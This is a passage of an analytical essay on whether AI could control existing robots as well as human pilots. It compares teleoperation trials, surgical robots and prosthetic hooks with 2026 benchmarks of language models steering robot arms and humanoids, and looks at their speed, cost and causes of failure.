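*Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) separates the effect of working remotely from the effect of the robot's body. Fifteen volunteers acted as remote experts and scanned a dummy both through a robot arm and through a person on the spot who followed their guidance. The total times differed by only 1.8%, which suggests that the delay came mostly from working at a distance. The person did hold the probe with a lighter and steadier force than the robot. Ultrasound is a gentle task with a light tool, so the result may not carry over to assembling furniture.

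### The Avatar XPRIZE

The largest public test of piloted robots was the final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, held in California in November 2022 with $8 million in prizes. Seventeen teams brought robots for a course of ten tasks with a 25-minute limit. The pilots were judges who had never used the systems, and each team had 45 minutes to train its judge. Using the robot, each judge had to drive to a desk, introduce themselves, repeat the instructions, flip a switch, drive about 40 metres, find a heavy canister among light ones, put it in a slot, drive through a narrow passage, remove a bolt with a power drill, and pick out a rough stone by touch alone.

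Four teams finished the course. The winner, NimbRo from Germany, took 5 minutes 50 seconds, and the others took between 11 and 25 minutes. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023), the organisers' account, gives results for the twelve best teams over two days. All of their runs got through the first four tasks, which needed little handling of objects. The share of runs that got through later tasks fell to 71% at the canister slot, 42% at the drill and 25% at the stone, partly because teams ran out of time.

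The organisers note that NimbRo averaged 35 seconds per task, which they call not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly. That average is a misleading measure of manual skill because it includes driving and a minute and a half of conversation. *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023), NimbRo's paper, lists 64 seconds for the drill task and 62 for the stone task. A person standing there could probably remove one bolt with a power drill in ten or fifteen seconds, so the best team in the world was perhaps five times slower at the hardest manual task.

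Some teams lost far more time. One team needed over nine minutes for the stone after an arm hit a bar and shut down, and two dropped their first drill and had to pick up a second. The robot took a long time to start moving in 32% of runs, and network faults were the most common cause of failure. Sophisticated hands didn't guarantee success. Tangible, the team behind the glove-controlled keyboard typing, came eighth in the semi-finals and didn't make the last twelve in the final.

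The course was also easier than an unfamiliar workplace. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) reports that teams had five months to adapt their robots to sample objects very similar to those on the course.

### Surgeons at the controls

Surgery is the most demanding work that people regularly do through robots. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot has been in American hospitals since 2000. The surgeon sits at a console with a magnified three-dimensional view and moves two handles, and it moves small jointed instruments inside the patient to match. For over twenty years the surgeon felt little or no force through the handles and had to judge the pull on a thread by watching the tissue stretch. Surgeons have still done more than ten million operations this way.

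The da Vinci 5, a surgical robot that American regulators cleared in 2024, can let the surgeon feel the forces on its instruments. Its manufacturer, Intuitive, reports that surgeons put up to 43% less force on tissue in preclinical tests when they had this feedback. That figure is the manufacturer's best case, but it is plausible that the feedback made surgeons gentler at work they could already do without it.

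Surgery with the da Vinci robot is strong evidence that a pilot can do delicate work by sight. It is weaker evidence about what cheap general-purpose robots can do, because a da Vinci costs around $2 million, an assistant stands at the bedside to change its instruments, and the surgeon trains for years.

Surgical trials also measure how much working through a robot slows people down. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues, 2026), 16 people, including three eye surgeons and six trainee surgeons, touched targets inside a simulated eye. They used the same instrument by hand and through a robot, so only the means of control changed. Everyone reached all five targets both ways without injuring the eye, but with the robot they took three times as long and moved the instrument at a quarter of the speed. They were still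 getting faster after four attempts, though the measures tied to the robot's speed limit and the range of its joints improved least. Some of the slowness was deliberate, because a robot for eye surgery scales down the surgeon's movements to make them more precise.

A general-purpose body may be able to do some of this work. In *LapSurgie* (2025), surgeons and novices steered a humanoid that held ordinary keyhole-surgery instruments. Their errors on practice exercises were similar to those with a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, but the humanoid was slower.

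### People with hooks and tongs

Operating a robot remotely means working with delays, poor views and awkward controls. People who use a hook in place of a hand have none of these problems, so they show more directly what a human brain can do with a simple gripper.

The classic split-hook prosthesis has two metal fingers. Its user opens them by moving a shoulder, which pulls a cable, and rubber bands close them. The fingers have no sensors, yet people with hooks dress, cook, drive and do farm and workshop jobs. In 2016, Robert Radocy won the arm-prosthesis race at the first Cybathlon, a competition for people using assistive technology. The race consisted of household tasks such as preparing breakfast and hanging up laundry. Radocy used a gripper powered by his own body, while some of his rivals had motorised hands with several moving fingers.

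A gripper that only opens and closes is evidently enough for a great deal of work if a person directs it. Surgeons operating without robots tie knots inside the body using long rods with small jaws at the end, and cooks turn food with tongs.

The comparison flatters robots in some ways, though. Most people with a hook have a natural hand on the other side and use it for the fine work. The hook is also attached to a living arm, which is quick, strong and springy, and the cable passes the force of the grip back to the shoulder. A rod or a pair of tongs likewise transmits knocks and vibrations to the hand that holds it. Hook users have therefore lost their fingertips but not all sense of force, unlike the pilot of a robot that measures none. (Experiments that numb people's fingers test the loss of touch more directly.)

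### Paid work in shops and homes

Telexistence, a Tokyo firm, has run the longest commercial trial of this kind with its shelf-stocking robots. Remote pilots in Manila step in when a robot drops a can. According to The Robot Report, each robot replaces one to three hours of store labour a day, worth $8 to $24 at Tokyo's minimum wage of about $8 an hour. The trial covers only one job, moving drinks onto racks, with a robot designed for it. Telexistence is now testing a newer model in some of Tokyo's 7-Eleven stores.

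The Canadian company Sanctuary AI tried a wider range of work in 2023. Over a week in a clothing shop near Vancouver, its piloted robot completed 110 kinds of retail task, by the company's count, including packing, labelling, folding and cleaning. The announcement gave no failure rates or times, so it doesn't show that the work was worth paying for. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* explains that the company also uses pilots to check its hardware, because there is little point in training an AI to pick up a glass if the robot's hand can't do it.

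Piloting robots has become a job in China too. The University of Georgia's *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job* describes workers at a start-up near Shenzhen who wear headsets and motion trackers to control humanoids meant for factories and convenience stores.

1X's NEO, a humanoid for the home, is the clearest case of a pilot getting little useful work out of a robot. In a *Wall Street Journal* test summarised by DroneXL (2025), a company operator controlled NEO's every movement. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher. A person can load those dishes in well under half a minute, so NEO was at least ten times slower. Inexperience probably doesn't explain the delay, since the pilot worked for the manufacturer, but we can't tell from the test how much of it came from the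 hands, the headset or a cautious speed limit. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, adds that NEO moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge.

NEO's hands have since improved a great deal. 凤凰网's *这个机器人的手，有点灵活过头了* (2026) reports that the hand 1X presented in July 2026 has 25 degrees of freedom, including three at the wrist, and sensors for pressure and slip. The year before, NEO could only handle larger things such as a vacuum cleaner. In the new demonstrations it tightens a light bulb, assembles Lego and picks grapes. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers reliable autonomy the missing part. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), NEO was on sale in October 2026, but an operator in a headset still controlled it. A timed repeat of the dishwasher test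 would show whether the better hands have made piloted housework any faster.

### Which work the premise covers

Pilots failed often at some of the tasks in these trials, but someone succeeded at every one of them:

| Task | Failures | Where pilots did better |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a spoon (Zhou and colleagues) | 12 of 40 by headset | 2 of 40 with force feedback and software guidance |
| Scooping soybeans (Zhou and colleagues) | 13 of 40 by headset | 1 of 40 with force feedback and software guidance |
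| Taking tubes out of a box and passing them between hands (Cheng and colleagues) | Half, with one camera | None, with two cameras |
| Removing a bolt with a drill (Avatar XPRIZE) | A third of the runs that got that far | Two teams succeeded on both days |
| Choosing a stone by touch (Avatar XPRIZE) | Two fifths of the runs that got that far | The same two teams succeeded on both days |

These results are limited evidence for the premise because the tasks aren't a fair sample of manual work. Researchers tend to choose tasks they expect their robots to complete, and most of these involved light objects on a table in clear view. The XPRIZE canister weighed about 1.2 kg, and none of the timed comparisons included wiring a house, sewing a sleeve or repairing a car.

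The premise therefore holds for sorting, stocking, folding, pouring, opening containers and other light handling where the pilot can see the work and a slip does little harm. It also holds for some very delicate work, such as surgery, with an expensive robot and a highly trained pilot. It is less certain where the pilot has to judge by feel or hold a power tool firmly. These trials provide almost no evidence either way for heavy work, cramped spaces and tightly fitted parts.

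A robot that can do a task may still be too slow to be profitable. If a robot costs $4 an hour to run with an AI in control and competes with a worker who costs $20 an hour, it breaks even at a fifth of the worker's pace. At the pace of Zhou and colleagues' headset pilots, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $43, and still $25 with software guidance. At the pace of Rayyan and colleagues' newcomers, it would cost roughly $13, though that comparison uses an unhurried person. An AI that only matched human pilots would therefore make money in some jobs and lose it in others. For existing robots to be as profitable as Byrnes expects, the AI would probably have to steer them considerably faster than people do. That seems possible where the delay comes from a pilot's hesitation or poor view, but not where the arm is already moving as fast as its motors or safety limits allow.

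## What general AI models can do at the controls

The second premise of the argument from remote control is that a human-level AI could steer existing robots at least as well as people can. Researchers can now test this on general AI models, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers built them mainly for writing, coding and office work, but the models also accept images, so a researcher can show them the pictures from a robot's cameras and let them choose its next movement.

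In 2025, general AI models were still bad at running errands with a robot. In Butter-Bench, a test that included finding a package of butter and delivering it to someone who had moved, the best models scored about 40% and people scored 95%, according to DIGITIMES. Models have since improved so quickly that results from July 2026 were out of date by September.

### Ways to connect a model to a robot

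To pick up a cup, a model working at the lowest level sets the torque of every motor many times a second and has to allow for the weight of the arm. It can also set the angle of each joint and leave the torques to the motor controllers. More commonly, it chooses where the gripper should go. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), models sent seven numbers for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far its jaws open. A standard calculation called inverse kinematics then finds joint angles that put the gripper there. When the arm stops, the model receives new pictures and chooses the next position.

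A model can also write a program that runs the robot, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the model between movements. Or it can supervise a policy trained on robot data. The policy generates each movement, and the model accepts, changes or replaces it before the robot moves. Engineers can add tools to any of these set-ups. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) suggests leaving the geometry to conventional software, for instance a tool that converts positions in the camera's view into the robot's coordinates.

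How the model is connected to the robot greatly affects the results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared several types of connection on simulated tasks from RoboDojo, a collection of 42 handling tasks. The model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and the trained policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence.

| Who chooses the movements | Success |
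|---|---|
| Model sets joint angles | 9.7% |
| Model sets gripper positions, one at a time | 15.6% |
| Model sets one to four gripper positions at a time, as it sees fit | 20.0% |
| Trained policy alone | 6.9% |
| Model sets goals, policy carries them out unchecked | 5.8% |
| Model checks the policy's movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Model checks the policy's movements and has notes from recorded examples | 54.2% |

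The last set-up was also the most expensive. AI companies charge by the token, and this set-up used seven and a half times as many tokens as the one in which the model set one gripper position at a time.

The model's successes fell by more than a third when it had to set joint angles. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found a larger drop, of roughly half to two thirds. But human pilots don't have to work out joint angles, so the fair comparison is with a model that chooses gripper positions.

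Making the commands too simple also lowers performance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a physical two-armed robot. It succeeded 25% of the time when it chose from a list of preset motions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it steered the arms itself using the cameras. A conventional control program succeeded 30% of the time on the harder test. Each attempt by the model cost about $5.

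Language models are better at writing programs for robots than at steering them, because they are good at coding. Anthropic reported that in its test with a robot dog, its model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the necessary software about 20 times faster than the fastest human team but struggled to move a beach ball precisely. In CaP-X, another test of writing control code, no model matched human programmers on the first try. But an agent that drafted several programs and combined them matched or beat the human code on four of seven tasks, according to The Decoder.

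### Anthropic's tests in July 2026

Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the broadest test before the autumn, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected twelve models from several companies to simulated machines. The simplest was a pendulum to balance, and the others included a robot dog with 12 joints, the Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and an arm with seven joints and a gripper. The researchers also let models steer a real robot dog around an office.

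A legged robot falls over if its commands arrive late. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing requires about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command. Even then, no model got the humanoid off the floor. Some models wrote programs that kept the robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, and several could walk it to a target when a ready-made walking policy moved its legs.

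The researchers let the simulator run while the models controlled the arm, since an arm fixed to a table can't fall over. Each model made five attempts at each of 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, choosing the gripper's movement at every step. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts. The newer models often reached the right object and touched it, but they seldom got much further.

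A simple pointing tool raised Mythos Preview's success on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The tool placed a small red X on the picture from the gripper's camera, and the model could move the X and look up which object was under it and how far away the object was. Colour maps of all the distances made little difference. The arm, the gripper and the model were the same with and without the pointer, so misjudging where the gripper was in relation to the object must have caused much of the trouble. The dog's pilots had a similar weakness, and a compass reading helped them more than most of the extra pictures did.

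On the real robot dog, the models made mistakes a person would not make. One model detected a rubbish bin, classed it as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark on the screen, and walked the dog into it. Another detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door. None of the models completed a lap of the office corridors.

The models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a trained policy that proposed the arm's movements, but they all did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview was the strongest model, but it overrode the policy too often. Supervision helped only with unfamiliar tasks. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed, some newer models succeeded occasionally, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts.

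MolmoAct's success also shows that the simulated arm could do most of the kitchen tasks, so the low scores under direct control came from poor piloting.

### What the newer models can do

Results improved in September with GPT-6 Astra. Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and how the fifth attempt looked remarkably good. For a while the model topped the RoboDojo ranking, ahead of models made specially for robots. Nvidia put it into ASPIRE, a system in which a model writes control programs, studies its failures and saves the methods that work. Overnight, success reached 99% on 80 simulated tasks from LIBERO-Pro, a variant of the benchmark on which Anthropic based its kitchen tasks, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). The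 score isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% from July, because ASPIRE's model writes programs and can revise them after a failure.

Models score lower on physical robots. Leet and colleagues tested nine models on the same two-armed robot with simple grippers. The six tasks were stacking bowls, putting three objects in a safe and closing it, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each model tried each task 20 times, with at most 40 movements per attempt and partial credit for unfinished work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best average score, 48.4%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Five of the nine models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, but most other attempts ended with the task partly done. An instance of GPT-6 Astra graded the videos of all attempts, including GPT-6 Astra's own, which is a weakness of the study.

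The record score in that test doubled about every 54 days between July and October. Scores rose at a similar pace on the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 benchmark, in which models steer two-armed robots through 16 tasks, 30 times each, and people check the results. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

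The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had done either, and all 143 of their valid attempts at the T-shirt had failed. Evidently the benchmark's robots could unfold a T-shirt all along, and the earlier attempts failed because of the models controlling them, not the grippers.

Success depends heavily on the kind of task:

- **Moving rigid objects** is close to reliable. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, whose authors used eight physical robots, the model picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials.
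- **Soft objects** are harder. On one of those robots, GPT-6 Astra folded cloth in two of four trials.
- **Tight fits** mostly fail. GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, as reported in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). On three of the eight robots, it tried to insert a plug 11 times and never succeeded.
- **Long errands** go wrong somewhere along the way. A wheeled robot that had to navigate and search for things succeeded in 9 of 23 trials.

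*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the research firm Artificial Analysis, tested in simulation whether models could make a humanoid walk, look around and use two hands. Each model controlled a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

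GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing packages on the way. The models did far worse at household work. In 90 episodes with a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

People steering robots with only simple grippers have loaded dishwashers and washing machines, so neither task seems to need an exceptional hand. Poor control is therefore the likelier explanation, though the G1's hands are different and the simulator may model cloth badly. Researchers could test this by having a practised person steer the same simulated humanoid.

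### General models against robot-trained ones

In some tests, general models now beat AI trained specifically to control robots. RoboColiseum, a simulation platform, compared both kinds in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The general models followed instructions and understood space far better than the specialised ones. But in tasks with more complicated movements, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, all four general models scored below a specialised policy called Paimon.

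A month later they had taken the lead in a broader ranking. The evaluation company Playground combines results from many benchmarks into a rating that works like a chess player's. For two policies whose ratings differ by *d* points, the odds that the higher-rated one gets the better score on a benchmark are:

odds = 10^(*d*/400)

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, with a rating of 2051, and Claude Fable 5.2 second. The best policy of October 2024, Physical Intelligence's π0, is rated about 1250. The 801-point gap gives Astra odds of about 100 to 1 of beating π0. The leader's odds of beating π0 had doubled every five months for two years, and since September they have doubled every five weeks. On precise tasks, there was no measurable progress in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months.

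These odds measure how often one policy outscores another, not how often it finishes the task, and a policy can outscore π0 just by getting a little further before it fails. On the hardest tasks in a benchmark with real robots, the best language model succeeds in only one in ten attempts. Playground reports that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Those totals include the failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

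### How far the models are from human pilots

The most direct way to test whether a model can control a robot as well as a practised person would be to give both the same arm, cameras and tasks. Leet and colleagues did not time any human pilots, so the best available comparison is with people who steered other robots.

The fastest set-up in their test, GPT-6 Astra on a premium service, finished one subtask every 66 seconds on average. A typical subtask was putting one object in the safe. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, graduate students with five minutes' practice sorted ten drink cans in the same time and never failed. The students had an easier job, and the model's average includes time lost on failed attempts, but those differences can't easily explain a tenfold gap.

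When controlling a physical G1, GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each run computing what to do. A single handling trial took more than an hour, but would have taken about six minutes if the computing had been instant. In simulated RoboDojo tasks, the standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, which the model took an average of 55 minutes to plan.

Leet and colleagues also recorded costs. The last column below shows the hourly price of running each model, calculated by multiplying cost by speed.

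| Model | Time per subtask | Cost per subtask | Computing cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, premium service | 1.1 min | $4.51 | $245 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.7 min | $1.22 | $43 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard service | 1.9 min | $1.67 | $53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 min | $0.38 | $5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 min | $0.97 | $7 |

In the rough calculation for a $20,000 robot, an AI working at half a person's pace broke even if its computing cost less than $7 an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash already costs less than that, but it works far more slowly. If a person takes three seconds to put an object in a safe by hand, the model takes more than 80 times as long. The work a person does in an hour would cost about $700 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $1,600 with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $20 for the worker.

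Today's general AI models do not control robots as well as human pilots do. They succeed nearly as often on easy tasks with rigid objects, but take many times as long. They are also less reliable with soft objects and on long jobs.

Speed and cost are improving quickly. Between July and early September, the best speed in Leet and colleagues' test rose by a factor of 4.4, and the lowest cost per subtask fell to less than a sixth of its July level. Different models set the two records, and the fastest model was also the most expensive.

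More time helps the models in simulation, where mistakes do no lasting damage. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6-Astra completed 81.9% of simulated RoboDojo tasks when given recorded examples to study and ten times the usual number of steps. That was about three times its score with the standard limit, but an average attempt took over three hours. Extra time is much less useful on physical robots, where a dropped glass stays broken and the motors heat up.

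### Why the models fail

A model could fail because it misunderstands the task, misjudges what it sees, forgets something, reacts too late or handles physical contact badly. It could also fail because the robot can't do the task.

Few failures now come from misunderstanding the task. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) collected attempts by GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks in which the model stated the purpose of each movement. The same model then judged from pictures whether the movement had achieved its purpose, and its verdicts agreed closely with people's on a sample of 400 movements. The robot acted on the wrong object or in the wrong order in only 0.2% of the failed movements. The main problem was missed or lost grasps in general handling, poor alignment in tight fits, and collisions in cluttered scenes.

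The 0.2% figure probably understates errors of judgement, because a movement counted as a wrong choice only if it contradicted the model's stated purpose, so a bad plan carried out faithfully would not count. The model was good at detecting its mistakes. It eventually corrected 58% of its failed movements, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failure that it had to fix.

**Perception** accounts for many of the missed grasps. Leet and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models using the same gripper. Camera placement also matters. When GPT-6 Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with one arm, its wrist camera didn't show the mouth of the vase, and it dropped the flower beside it. With a two-armed robot, the model moved the free arm, without being told to,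 until that arm's camera showed the opening, and then succeeded. Adding a camera would have been another way to make up for the badly placed one.

A model can also recognise an object but grip it badly. In RoboColiseum, one model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly. After the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

**Memory** matters more in long jobs. When RoboColiseum's testers took away the record of earlier steps, GPT-6 Astra's successes at putting a block in a box fell from four out of four to two out of four. In both failures it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. But when Berman and colleagues removed most of the record in their arm tests of the July models, only one model did significantly worse, presumably because the others hadn't been using it much.

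In a simulated flat, GPT-6 Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then began carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. A person would usually close the door without planning it. The model seemed to track only what its current step required.

**Slow reactions** cause failures as well as delays. In the same flat, the simulation kept running while the model computed. GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but took about 90 seconds to do it, and the egg charred. A faster copy would have cooked it properly.

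**Contact** problems may come partly from the hardware. The bowls in Leet and colleagues' test had thin walls, so the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. With a touch sensor, the model could have told the difference. The stronger models got around this by lifting the gripper slightly and looking, while the weaker ones kept regrasping bowls they already held. The missing sensor slowed the work but did not prevent success.

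### Failures that may come from the robot

One of the six tasks in that test, standing bottles up, was close to the limit of what the equipment could do. The robot's arms had to extend almost fully to reach the bottles, and the set-up also restricted how far the grippers could tilt. In 180 attempts, models stood one bottle up six times and never stood up two. The layout was poor, and moving the bottles closer would probably have helped every pilot, human or AI, so these results don't reflect a limit on what robot arms can do.

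Overheating stopped several trials on physical robots. Both attempts to collect flowers with a wheeled humanoid ended when its torso overheated. On another robot, the finger joints stalled under load, and the hand reached 62°C before the attempt stopped. Gemini 4 Argon took so long to make each decision that the arms of Leet and colleagues' robot sometimes stayed stretched out until one overheated.

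Slow control contributed to some of these faults, because a slow pilot keeps the robot's arm raised for longer. But a robot doing paid work would have to run all day, and a faster pilot would use the time saved to start the next job. A motor that overheats from carrying a load would overheat under any pilot who made it carry the same load for as long.

GPT-6 Astra tried three times to grasp a toy with that robot's multi-fingered hands and failed each time. After the researchers wrote out the finger movements for a grasp, the model succeeded three times out of three, so the hand was capable of the grasp.

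The plug failures are the hardest to attribute to either the model or the arms. Two of the eleven attempts ended when the arm stopped after a collision fault. The others failed possibly because of blurred views, arms that are not accurate enough, or the lack of any sense of the plug catching on the edge of the socket. The trials with human pilots don't help identify the cause, because they included almost no tightly fitting parts. A trial of practised people using the same three arms would help to show whether the model or the arms caused the failures.

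Most failures with a traceable cause thus come from the AI model controlling the robot. Newer models have repeatedly succeeded where older ones failed with the same equipment, or have succeeded after someone gave them better information. This fits the view that software is currently the main limit in light table-top work. The tests barely covered heavy or continuous work, so the same conclusion can't be drawn there. And while a model still can't load a dishwasher, its failures don't show what limits the robot's hands would impose on a more capable model.

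### Whether a smarter model is a better pilot

The argument from remote control assumes that an AI good enough at thinking will also be good at controlling robots. Playground's data offers some support for this. Across 21 language models, those that did better on 13 coding tests also tended to have higher robot ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The link isn't surprising, since many of these models control robots by writing code, but it means that robot skill has largely improved alongside a skill that companies were improving for other reasons. Anthropic wrote that its robot-dog results did not come from a concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

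The newest leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have robot ratings 382 and 190 points above what their coding scores predict. Allowing for general intelligence scores as well hardly changes either figure. Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but this is a guess, since the companies' training data isn't public. Better vision or spatial reasoning could also explain the higher ratings.

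If Playground is right, a model that matched people at every desk job might still be mediocre at controlling robots until someone trained it on them. That would weaken the claim that human-level thinking automatically brings parity. It would give little support to the opposite view, though, because people also need practice to steer a robot well, and a few months of extra training at an AI company is a small obstacle compared with inventing a new kind of hand.

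Playground projects that, at the pace since September, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year, taking about three minutes and costing about $12 per task. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection extends a three-month trend over twelve months, so it could easily be wrong. It also assumes that better control can fix the remaining failures. If some tasks need a sense of touch that the robots lack, progress on those tasks will stall however much the models improve.

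## Reaction speed, practice and models trained for robots

General AI models often choose a sensible next movement, but they take minutes to do jobs that a person finishes in seconds. Faster computing would fix part of that. People also move well because they have practised, and robot companies substitute for practice by training separate models on recordings of physical work. The assumption that a human-level AI could steer robots as well as people do therefore holds only if the AI would have quick reactions and practised skill, or could acquire them.

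### One turn of the control loop

Suppose a robot's gripper is holding a glass that starts to slip. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so the newest one may be 33 milliseconds old. The policy might need another 50 milliseconds to turn it into new joint positions. The command then travels to the motor controllers, the motors build up force and the jaws tighten. These delays add up:

total delay = sensing + computing + sending + moving

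The glass keeps moving in the meantime. An object sliding across a table at a steady speed *v* travels *v* × *t* during a delay of *t* seconds. An object in free fall drops ½*gt*² in that time, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared.

| Delay | Typical of | Slide at half a metre a second | Free fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | A fast robot controller | 5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 70 milliseconds | A person's grip tightening by reflex | 3.5 cm | 2.4 cm |
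| 250 milliseconds | A person reacting to something they see | 12.5 cm | 31 cm |
| 2 seconds | A quick language model | 1 m | On the floor |

A glass dropped from one metre lands after 0.45 seconds. The language models in Anthropic's July tests needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each command, so none of them could have caught it.

A delay does less harm when the controller can predict what will happen. People catch balls despite their slow eyes and nerves because they aim for where the ball will be. A slow controller can also choose cautious methods, such as setting a glass down before loosening the grip. Much table-top work tolerates slow reactions because the objects stay still between movements. Working at a normal pace is harder. According to Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, the April 2026 announcement of a robot model, friction behaves differently at higher speeds, camera images blur, and the policy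 has less time to react.

The control rate is separate from the delay. Many policies output a batch of movements at once, say 50 commands covering the next second, and compute the next batch while the robot carries out the current one. The robot then receives 50 commands a second even if each batch takes a third of a second to compute. The movement is smooth, but the robot can't respond to a surprise until a new batch arrives. Physical Intelligence has a method for joining these batches, which it says keeps large models fast and precise despite long delays.

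### A slow planner and a fast policy

Many humanoids use two AI models to get around the delay, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. One makes a plan, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns each step into low-level commands. In the version Google DeepMind (2025) describes, the planner gives instructions in ordinary language, estimates whether each step has worked, and can search the web for information such as local recycling rules.

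The planner can be slow because a step such as "put the can in the blue bin" takes several seconds, but it still has to detect when a step is finished. Google tests this by having the planner find the right moment in a video, for instance when to stop pouring coffee. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 40 millilitres a second, that error leaves the cup about 38 millilitres too full or too empty, so any finer timing has to come from the fast policy.

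The humanoid maker Figure has added a third layer. According to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, the top layer reasons about the task, the middle one connects all the sensors to all the motors, and the bottom one handles whole-body balance and coordination. Figure says the middle layer sets new joint targets 200 times a second and the bottom layer adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second. The robot has worked in a kitchen for four minutes without help, completing 61 actions that mixed walking with handling objects.

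Human bodies divide the work in a similar way. When an object starts to slip, the fingers tighten before the person notices. Practice also moves skills out of conscious control. A learner driver thinks about each gear change, while an experienced driver can change gear during a conversation. A language model that chooses every gripper position is like the learner and may remain so, because its hundredth attempt takes as much computing as its first unless someone uses the results to train a faster policy.

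### How developers train the fast policy

Most vision-language-action models learn partly from remote-control demonstrations. A pilot does a task many times while the robot records its camera images and the pilot's commands. With *o*ₜ for what the robot senses at moment *t* and *a*ₜ for the pilot's command, the developers adjust the policy π to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖²

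The sum is smallest when the policy does exactly what the pilot did. If the pilot hesitated before each grasp, a policy that also hesitates gets a smaller sum than one that moves straight in. This is a serious drawback when experienced headset pilots take ten times as long as people using their hands. A reader of an essay by Levine likewise commented that a model trained on such data learns to solve problems the way a person steering a robot would.

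Developers can loosen this limit by discarding the worst demonstrations or playing the recordings back faster. To go well beyond the pilot, the policy has to learn by trial. In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task itself and the developers score the result, for example:

score = 1 for success − 0.01 × seconds taken

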